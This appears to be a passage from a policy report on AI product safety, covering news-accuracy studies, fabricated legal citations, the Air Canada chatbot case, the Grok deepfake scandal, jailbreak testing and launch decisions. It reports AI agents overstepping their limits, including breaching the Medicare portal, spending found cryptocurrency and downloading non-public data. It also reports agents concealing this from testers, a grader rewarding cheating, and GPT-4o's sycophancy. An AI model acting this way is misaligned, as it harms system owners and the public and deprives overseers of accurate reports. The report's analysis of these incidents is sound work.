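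The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and others on a larger test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and professional journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers.

EBU (2025) reports that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Some 31 percent had a serious problem with sources, such as a missing or incorrect attribution, and 20 percent had a major problem with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Including minor problems, 81 percent of the answers had a problem of some kind, according to ASIS International.

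Gemini accounts for much of the 45 percent. It had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. The assistants had also improved since a BBC study published in February 2025, in which 51 percent of answers had significant problems. The comparable figure in the new study was 37 percent. All these figures describe the assistants of 2025, not current ones. The broadcasters are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

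### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose a much better product makes one serious error in every 100,000 answers. If it gives 100 million answers a day, it makes 1,000 serious errors a day, or 365,000 a year. That volume is realistic for a popular product. Google says 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month, according to Dataconomy. If each of them saw only one answer a month, the total would be about 83 million answers a day.

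An individual user who read ten answers a day would come across a serious error about once every 27 years, and would have little reason to keep checking them.

### Invented citations in court

Opponents and judges have a reason to check court filings. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist.

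The database had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

These counts leave out invented citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer caught before filing, or that a judge handled without a written decision. A researcher writing for Stanford CIS sampled the database and left out a case in which a court had questioned an attorney about hallucinations in a brief, because there was no written opinion yet. The database may also include some human errors, since it lists the use of AI in some entries only as "implied". Nobody knows how many filings rely on AI, so the counts can't give an error rate. Some of the growth may come from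 judges and opponents checking more carefully.

Courts have mostly put the responsibility on the person who files. UNC Law Library mentions a state rule requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist. The company that made the product usually isn't a party to the case.

### The Air Canada ruling

In one well-known case, Air Canada was held responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. In fact, Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount afterwards, and the airline refused.

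Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

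The ruling rested on negligent misrepresentation, a legal claim that long predates chatbots. It doesn't bind other courts, and few people will bring a case over a few hundred dollars. It also dealt with a false statement by a chatbot that could not take actions.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Agents can do damage directly. Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. Most took place in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. Many involved models in training or testing, not finished products. Researchers call this misalignment, which means that a model fails to follow instructions or takes actions its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted.

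One model needed to make a payment to complete a test, so it used money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet that it had found on the internet. Its written reasoning included doubt about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes another agent that was assigned to look up public information but got into an organization's internal system, made changes there and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It did not tell the testers what it had done. Other models uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them as sources, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

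Models may take wrong actions for a reason similar to why they guess. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had blocked its request. The AI model grading the task did not consistently flag the intrusion and marked some of the answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that a model is more likely to cheat again if the grading program fails to detect the cheating and rewards it.

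The 19 cases don't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI said the first six reports it published in September were neither a measure of frequency nor a complete account. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

### The breach of the Medicare portal

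One of those organizations was Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's account. In June 2026, the company was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It did not intend to release the model. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI intended it to use published statistics.

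The model first tried to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It found that the portal's server would run commands sent through the public reporting page without requiring an account or password. It used this flaw to read internal files, retrieve aggregate statistics and credentials, and write files to the server.

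Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct the response to the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of earlier runs. The company began that review after agents in a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, at an address for public tips that staff checked once a day. Staff saw the message the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office found out on September 19, and he announced the breach on September 24. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

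The email was also wrong about credentials. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed them, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this. OpenAI's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said that the model had retrieved credentials. By then, the agency had rated the impact as "low", based partly on the earlier account.

OpenAI and the Australian government both judged the direct harm to be small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held only aggregated statistics. Albanese agreed, but added that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

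The government was angrier about the agent's conduct and the late notice. Albanese said the portal had refused the agent, which "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI apologized for the breach and for how it responded. The police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November, the government announced plans to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had already told parliament they would welcome this requirement.

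### Whether reliability belongs in a security standard

An agent's wrong actions can breach systems and data whether or not anyone intended a breach. This is the main argument for including reliability in a security standard, even though security usually means protection against an adversary. The Medicare breach had no adversary, but Services Australia still had to investigate an intrusion, repair the flaw and take the portal offline, as it would have after a criminal attack.

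OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. When its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, the company did not tell the public, later explaining that this had not been a security incident. After criticism, it said it would write criteria for reporting unauthorized activity that falls short of a breach. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, now counts the "unintended actions of AI agents" among new threats.

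The same precautions often protect against both mistakes and attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that excessive access and automated actions without adequate safeguards can create new attack paths. Requiring confirmation before an email assistant deletes messages protects the user from both planted instructions and the assistant's misunderstandings.

False answers can also help attackers. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

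The first argument for treating accuracy as a matter of product quality is that a threshold is hard to set. One wrong answer in 100 may be tolerable in a recipe search but not in advice about drug doses, and the same chatbot may handle both. A badly chosen measure could also make products worse. Requiring a minimum share of correct answers would reward guessing, and a product could meet a limit on wrong answers by refusing most questions. An auditor also can't measure whether a product "answers accurately" unless the standard specifies the questions and how to score the answers.

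Other rules already deal with false statements. Moffatt won under ordinary civil law, and courts can sanction lawyers who don't check their citations. The broadcasters asked regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. These remedies are patchy, but a security inspector would have no particular skill at judging whether a news summary is accurate.

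It makes more sense to separate actions from statements. A security standard should limit what an agent can do to systems and data, whatever the cause. It should also cover statements that software or a programmer is likely to act on, as with the invented packages. The accuracy of other answers is better left to consumer law, professional rules and published tests. Some cases will still be hard to classify, such as a false answer about a drug that leads a nurse to give the wrong dose.

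Even a standard that covered actions would not have prevented the Medicare breach if it had applied only at launch, because OpenAI never meant to launch that model. Simple permission limits might not have been enough either, because the model sent its commands through the same public page as ordinary visitors, so a rule that let it visit the portal would also have let it attack the portal. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, but it can't do that to a finished product that has to search the web, so such a product also needs monitoring. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off when one uses the internet unexpectedly. As a result, Kwon said, OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about another unauthorized access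 within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

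## How products are used to harm other people

People misuse AI products in three ways. Sometimes the product does what they ask, because its maker designed it to allow the request or never thought to prevent it. If the product would normally refuse, a user may find a jailbreak. And anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Different kinds of misuse call for different requirements before launch. A standard can forbid a company to release a harmful function until the company limits what the function does. It can also require a minimum resistance to jailbreaks, which testers measure by attacking the product. For an open-weight model, testers have to judge what the model can do without safeguards, because some people will use it that way.

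### The Grok image editor

xAI's assistant Grok has been able to make images since August 2024. xAI then extended this ability, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In March 2025, users of the social network X, a sister company of xAI, could start asking Grok's public account for images. About a month later, they could also ask it to edit existing ones. A new model in July was better at keeping a person's face recognizable. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people.

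Within days, users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok's account was posting the results publicly in the same threads. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on December 31, when xAI's founder, Elon Musk, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

Much of the harm seems to have come from a function that worked as xAI had built it. X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who, they said, got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Jailbreaking of this kind may explain some of the most explicit images, but it doesn't explain the images of people in bikinis. Musk had posted a bikini image himself, and X did not announce a block on such pictures of real people until mid-January. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin,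 2026), Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, also alleges that the company marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity.

xAI had considered the danger. Its privacy assessment mentioned that people could use a model like Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as a "low" risk, given the safeguards in place, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. Nor did xAI assess the public account separately, since it regarded the account as just another way to reach the same functions. For the person in the photograph the difference was large. An image made on Grok's own website stayed private unless the user shared it, whereas the account published every image it made in a public thread.

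*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the act assessed Grok. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a low risk.

The Canadian office concluded that robust safeguards at launch could probably have prevented the harmful images while still letting users edit images. These images are a stronger argument for a launch requirement than Sydney's long conversations, because xAI didn't need unusual foresight to see the risk, which it had written down but then underestimated.

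### How many images there were

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of these images and another to judge whether the images were sexual. They checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

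The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualized images for a slightly longer period, December 29 to January 8. It classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualized and scaled that share up to all 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

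The estimate of 3 million has little sampling error, but it depends on how the center defined "sexualized" and is not a count of victims. The center counted men and children as well as women, and its definition included underwear and swimwear. It also did not determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

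A third group found a similar share in a different sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 percent of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

### What the companies changed

The companies say they learned of the problem on December 28 and began removing images at once. They made the main technical changes eleven days later, on January 8, when X restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying users and xAI blocked the account from making sexualized deepfakes. xAI told the Canadian office that on January 14 it extended this block to Grok's website and app.

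Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the website and app still let users generate sexual content in private. The public account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

By January 13 and 14, the changes had reduced the share of images with people in minimal attire from over half to close to 10 percent in AI Forensics' samples. X told the Canadian office that Grok's violations had dropped by about half, but the office noted that X had not given the starting number. xAI later stopped non-paying users from making images in the app's main image tool and improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing.

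The problem remained in November 2026. According to the complaint, as summarized in FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026), Virginia's investigators used a test account shortly before the state sued to turn ordinary photos of real people into sexualized images, and Grok did not ask about consent.

### What regulators have done so far

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia lifted its block after X announced more safeguards, and the Philippines lifted its block after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

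Formal investigations have taken much longer. In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken privacy law because they had no valid consent from the people in the pictures and a reasonable person would not consider such use of their images appropriate. The companies argued that users bear the primary responsibility for what they generate. The office replied that the companies had developed and hosted the tool and offered it commercially. It recommended that they suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. They declined, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports. The office did not consider the matter resolved. In a statement, the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the case showed the need for a law with fines and binding orders.

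Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation into X on January 12 and can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In February it decided that xAI, which made the model, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the case covers only the social network. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content on October 14 and had made no finding by then, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December.

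In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under consumer protection laws. The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns both companies. Its AI subsidiary responded that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

The scandal has also led to a launch requirement. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such images, as Kitson explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. An auditor can't measure a term like "adequate", and the Commission's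 guidelines for applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule, since X already had to assess and reduce such risks. The earlier rule, however, applied to very large platforms and let X leave Grok out of its reports three years in a row. The new rule applies to the AI system itself, whoever offers it.

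### How long a jailbreak takes

Safeguards that work against ordinary users may fail against someone determined to get around them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of leading models by trying to extract answers that the companies' policies forbid. It found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents these results and covers models released up to October 2025.

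Jailbreaks have become harder to find in at least one area. The Institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later model took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

Both tests concerned requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories. Companies had trained their models further in how to refuse, added separate models to monitor conversations, and begun fixing known jailbreaks faster. The Institute found much less progress outside biology, where some recent models still failed to resist basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. This is partly because a category is easier to block when few people have a legitimate need for it. Much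 of what would help a criminal break into a computer network is also useful to the people defending it.

As with prompt injection, more capable models aren't automatically more resistant. The Institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it, which a launch standard can influence.

Every system the Institute tested would have failed a standard that required a product to have no jailbreaks. If the standard had instead required products to withstand, for example, several hours of expert attack in the most dangerous categories, the earlier model would have failed and the later one would have passed. The number of hours would depend on the testers' skill and would go out of date as attackers learned. Seven hours is not much for a committed group, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, other people can copy it without skill. But a company that runs the model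 on its own computers can then repair the weakness for everyone and close the accounts of people who used it.

### Models that nobody can recall

The maker of an open-weight model can't see or block harmful requests, because the model runs on the computers of whoever downloaded it. The maker can publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps working, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to update. A recall also fails, because the maker can take down its own download page but not the copies of the weights that other people may already have modified and published under another name.

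Removing the safeguards takes little effort. A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, and basic techniques can undo it. A filter is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. The Institute reports only limited progress on protecting open-weight models, even in academic research. The most promising idea is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Early evidence suggests this can work without damaging useful abilities, but nobody knows yet how well it works in practice.

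The arguments for open release are nonetheless strong. More developers can build on and adapt an open model, which makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology. Outside researchers can inspect the model instead of relying on what its maker chooses to publish. A hospital can run it on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. The maker also can't withdraw the model, raise its price or change its behavior after people have come to depend on it.

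These benefits probably outweigh the harm for most models, but probably not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the maker cannot take back the weights once they are published, testing has to come first, and it should include an attempt to retrain the model for harmful purposes. Testing only whether the original model refuses harmful requests would reveal little about the retrained versions that criminals would use.

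### Restricted access to Mythos

A company can also limit a model to selected users. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to release it to the public. Governments already had early access to some models for testing, but Anthropic gave Mythos to companies that would use it in their work.

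Anthropic gave eleven partner organizations access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability.

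Some critics thought the warnings were partly marketing. The security company AISLE gave the relevant pieces of code to small, cheap models, some of them open-weight, and reported that they could identify several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. Their task was easier than Mythos's because somebody had already picked out the code to look at, but the result still suggested that the head start was smaller than it seemed. Other critics objected that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves first, and that it had mostly chosen large American firms. A small business or a foreign hospital running the same software had to wait for its suppliers.

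Restricting access also works only if people can't get around the restriction. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor. Anthropic could still revoke their access.

### What a product adds

Critics of Mythos's restrictions were partly arguing about marginal risk, the harm a product adds beyond what people could already do without it. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. For a given threat, such as email fraud, they would first establish how bad the problem already is and how well existing defenses work. Then they would look for evidence that the model makes it worse and ask how easily defenders could adapt.

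How much AI products add to the risk of harm varies a great deal between threats. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used advanced AI models than for those who had only the internet. For example, if 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the AI group would have. The study did not measure whether anyone could carry out the protocol. In another experiment, the Institute had people research political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Belief in misinformation fell by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, so the chatbot added no risk on that measure.

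Other tools for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok, and many still do. On the day the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular such websites in the EU remained accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. But Grok made the images much easier to produce and gave them an audience. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest earlier sites, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, though the comparison is rough because videos take more work than single pictures. Most of what Grok added came from the button and the public account, and xAI could have limited both on its own before launch.

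How much a jailbreak adds to the danger depends on what the best unguarded alternative can do. If an open-weight model can already give the same dangerous answer, jailbreaking a commercial product adds little, and strict safeguards on that product will mostly frustrate honest users. If no such model exists, strong safeguards can delay misuse until open models catch up. The Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare for new threats. This is a reason for a standard to require the most resistance to jailbreaks where a model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't.

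An open-weight model also passes the test if it is no more capable than the ones people can already download. The test is less reliable for a long series of releases, because each model may add only a little to the last. Ten in a row could pass even if together they gave novices a dangerous new ability. Testers can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with the internet alone. But they would then sometimes object to a model whose dangerous abilities were already freely available, and blocking it would protect hardly anyone.

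## Why products are released before they are secure

xAI could have limited Grok's "Edit Image" button before launch, and DeepSeek could have put a password on its database. People often explain such lapses by haste: companies race each other to market and cut their testing short. But a product can also fail because its maker tested for the wrong thing, or because the maker knew of a risk and judged that waiting would cost more than launching. A rule that made every company wait two months would help only where a lack of time was the problem.

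### What the incident counts can show

Reports of AI incidents are rising fast, which fits the idea that companies are moving too fast. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022, the yearly number had stayed below 100. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts another 148 that the editors added from May through July 2026. A second database, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, uses software to collect cases from news in many languages. It contained about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. Its monthly number of incidents reached 435 in January 2026, the highest up to then.

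These numbers depend heavily on who is looking. While checking reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local news for earlier cases, and as a result at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Another of the new entries is a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The OECD's total also includes hazards that have not caused harm. Its entries for December 2 include a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and a warning by Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity, neither of which is much evidence of whether a product was ready for launch.

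Many failures never enter an incident database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognize that an AI product caused it, keep a record and report it, and then an editor has to pick up the report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these steps as a series of filters that make dramatic harm to English-speaking people with the means to complain more likely to be recorded. A theft like the one in the Gemini calendar demonstration could go unnoticed, because the victim would see only a normal answer.

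Even a complete count of incidents would not measure how risky the products are. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a count can rise because each use has become more dangerous, because people use AI more, or because they report more of what goes wrong. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

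Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to compare incidents with use. Their incident index combines public incident reports, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. Their usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew by about 100 percent a year and the usage index by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources.

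Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the paper acknowledges that its data is weak. It has only three yearly figures, and the incident index combines real harm with misuse that the companies caught in time. Still, the best available estimate is that AI products have become safer per use while the total number of incidents has nearly quadrupled. In a survey of organizations cited by Stanford HAI, the share reporting any AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent.

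### What comparison would isolate speed

None of these figures includes how long anyone tested a product. To find out whether haste causes failures, a researcher would have to compare similar products with similar numbers of users, some tested briefly and some at length, and count the serious flaws found in each during, say, the first six months after launch. The researcher would also need data on launches that went well, which incident databases leave out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, notes that people seldom report safeguards that worked.

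Comparing incidents across products tested for different lengths of time could still mislead. Companies probably test longest when they are worried about a product, so the products with the longest tests might also have the most incidents, even if the testing helped. The best evidence would come from a launch date that moved for an unrelated reason, such as a delayed chip delivery.

This is closer to being possible for self-driving cars than for chatbots. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also has records of the miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per mile. A researcher who also knew how long each company had tested each version could check whether less testing led to more incidents. Nobody collects comparable figures for AI assistants. The remaining evidence comes from individual release decisions,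 where researchers can ask what the company knew at the time and whether more testing would have changed anything.

### Microsoft Recall

On May 20, 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for new Windows computers that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search everything that has appeared there. Microsoft planned to release it on June 18. It had not first offered Recall to the volunteers who normally try out new Windows features.

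The security researcher Kevin Beaumont ran an early copy and found that Recall kept the text from these pictures in an ordinary, unencrypted database. Malicious software running under the user's account could copy months of emails, messages and bank details in seconds. Another researcher published a free tool that extracted the data. On June 7, Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, and would require the user to sign in with a face, fingerprint or PIN before viewing the history. Six days later it postponed the release. It then redesigned the storage to keep the data encrypted in an isolated part of the computer, and released Recall generally in April 2025.

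Microsoft knew how Recall stored its data without testing it, because its own engineers had designed the storage. The risk was familiar, since criminals had been stealing files from people's computers for decades. On May 3, less than three weeks before the announcement, Satya Nadella had also told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, such as releasing new features. A hurried schedule may have contributed, but a short design review by a skeptical engineer should have caught the problem. Outsiders were able to force a change because Microsoft had announced the product four weeks before it was due to ship.

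### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release it in unusual detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Before launch, the combined version did generally well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. It released the update because the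 test results and user feedback were good, despite the expert testers' concerns.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the developer instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and user trials over the experts' doubts.

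Two more months of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results. It might have helped to spend a few days finding out why the testers were uneasy, and to have a rule that their unease could stop a launch. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases. After the rollback, the company promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even if it could not measure them precisely.

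### Shorter tests for o3

The most direct evidence of haste also dates from April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, and one said they discovered dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. The same article mentions an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party in 2024 before its safety team had run the tests.

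The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says the new model was o3, and that sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. A former employee criticized OpenAI for testing intermediate versions of models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI answered that the two versions were nearly identical and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

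The number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a model gets, because automation can do in hours what once took people weeks. But if experienced testers took two months to find something in GPT-4, it is hard to be confident in a few days of testing on a more capable model. The accounts show that people inside the process felt rushed, but they include no example of a flaw that reached users as a result.

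### A launch that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

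Competition continued, so a company under pressure can evidently still stop a launch when a test result justifies it and the company's rules allow that result to affect the decision. Outside pressure may also have helped. The news came four days after Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal, when another misbehaving agent would have been especially embarrassing.

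In three of these cases the company had relevant information beforehand. Microsoft knew how Recall stored its data, OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and OpenAI's tests had found problems in GPT-6.1 Astra. Only the Astra tests stopped a launch before the public knew of the product's problems. Haste probably makes a company more likely to miss a flaw or release the product despite it, but it can't be the whole cause. A company's willingness to act on known problems also depends partly on what it stands to lose.

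### Buyers cannot see security

Economists have long known that markets can fail to reward quality that buyers can't see. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why with the example of used cars. Suppose the cars' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, q, and a buyer would value it at 1.5q, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars sell at the same price, p, and only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. For any price up to 2, the average quality on offer is p/2, so an average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car sells at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

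A careful AI company has a similar problem, although the market for AI products has not collapsed. If it spends an extra $10 million on making its assistant harder to attack, the customer sees the same chat window and has little reason to pay more. Attack success rates are many times higher for some models than for others, but customers can't tell this from using the products. Companies could publish comparable test results, but they mostly don't. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report their models' scores on common tests of ability, but its table of safety and security results was mostly empty. Of the seven models it compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the nine safety tests.

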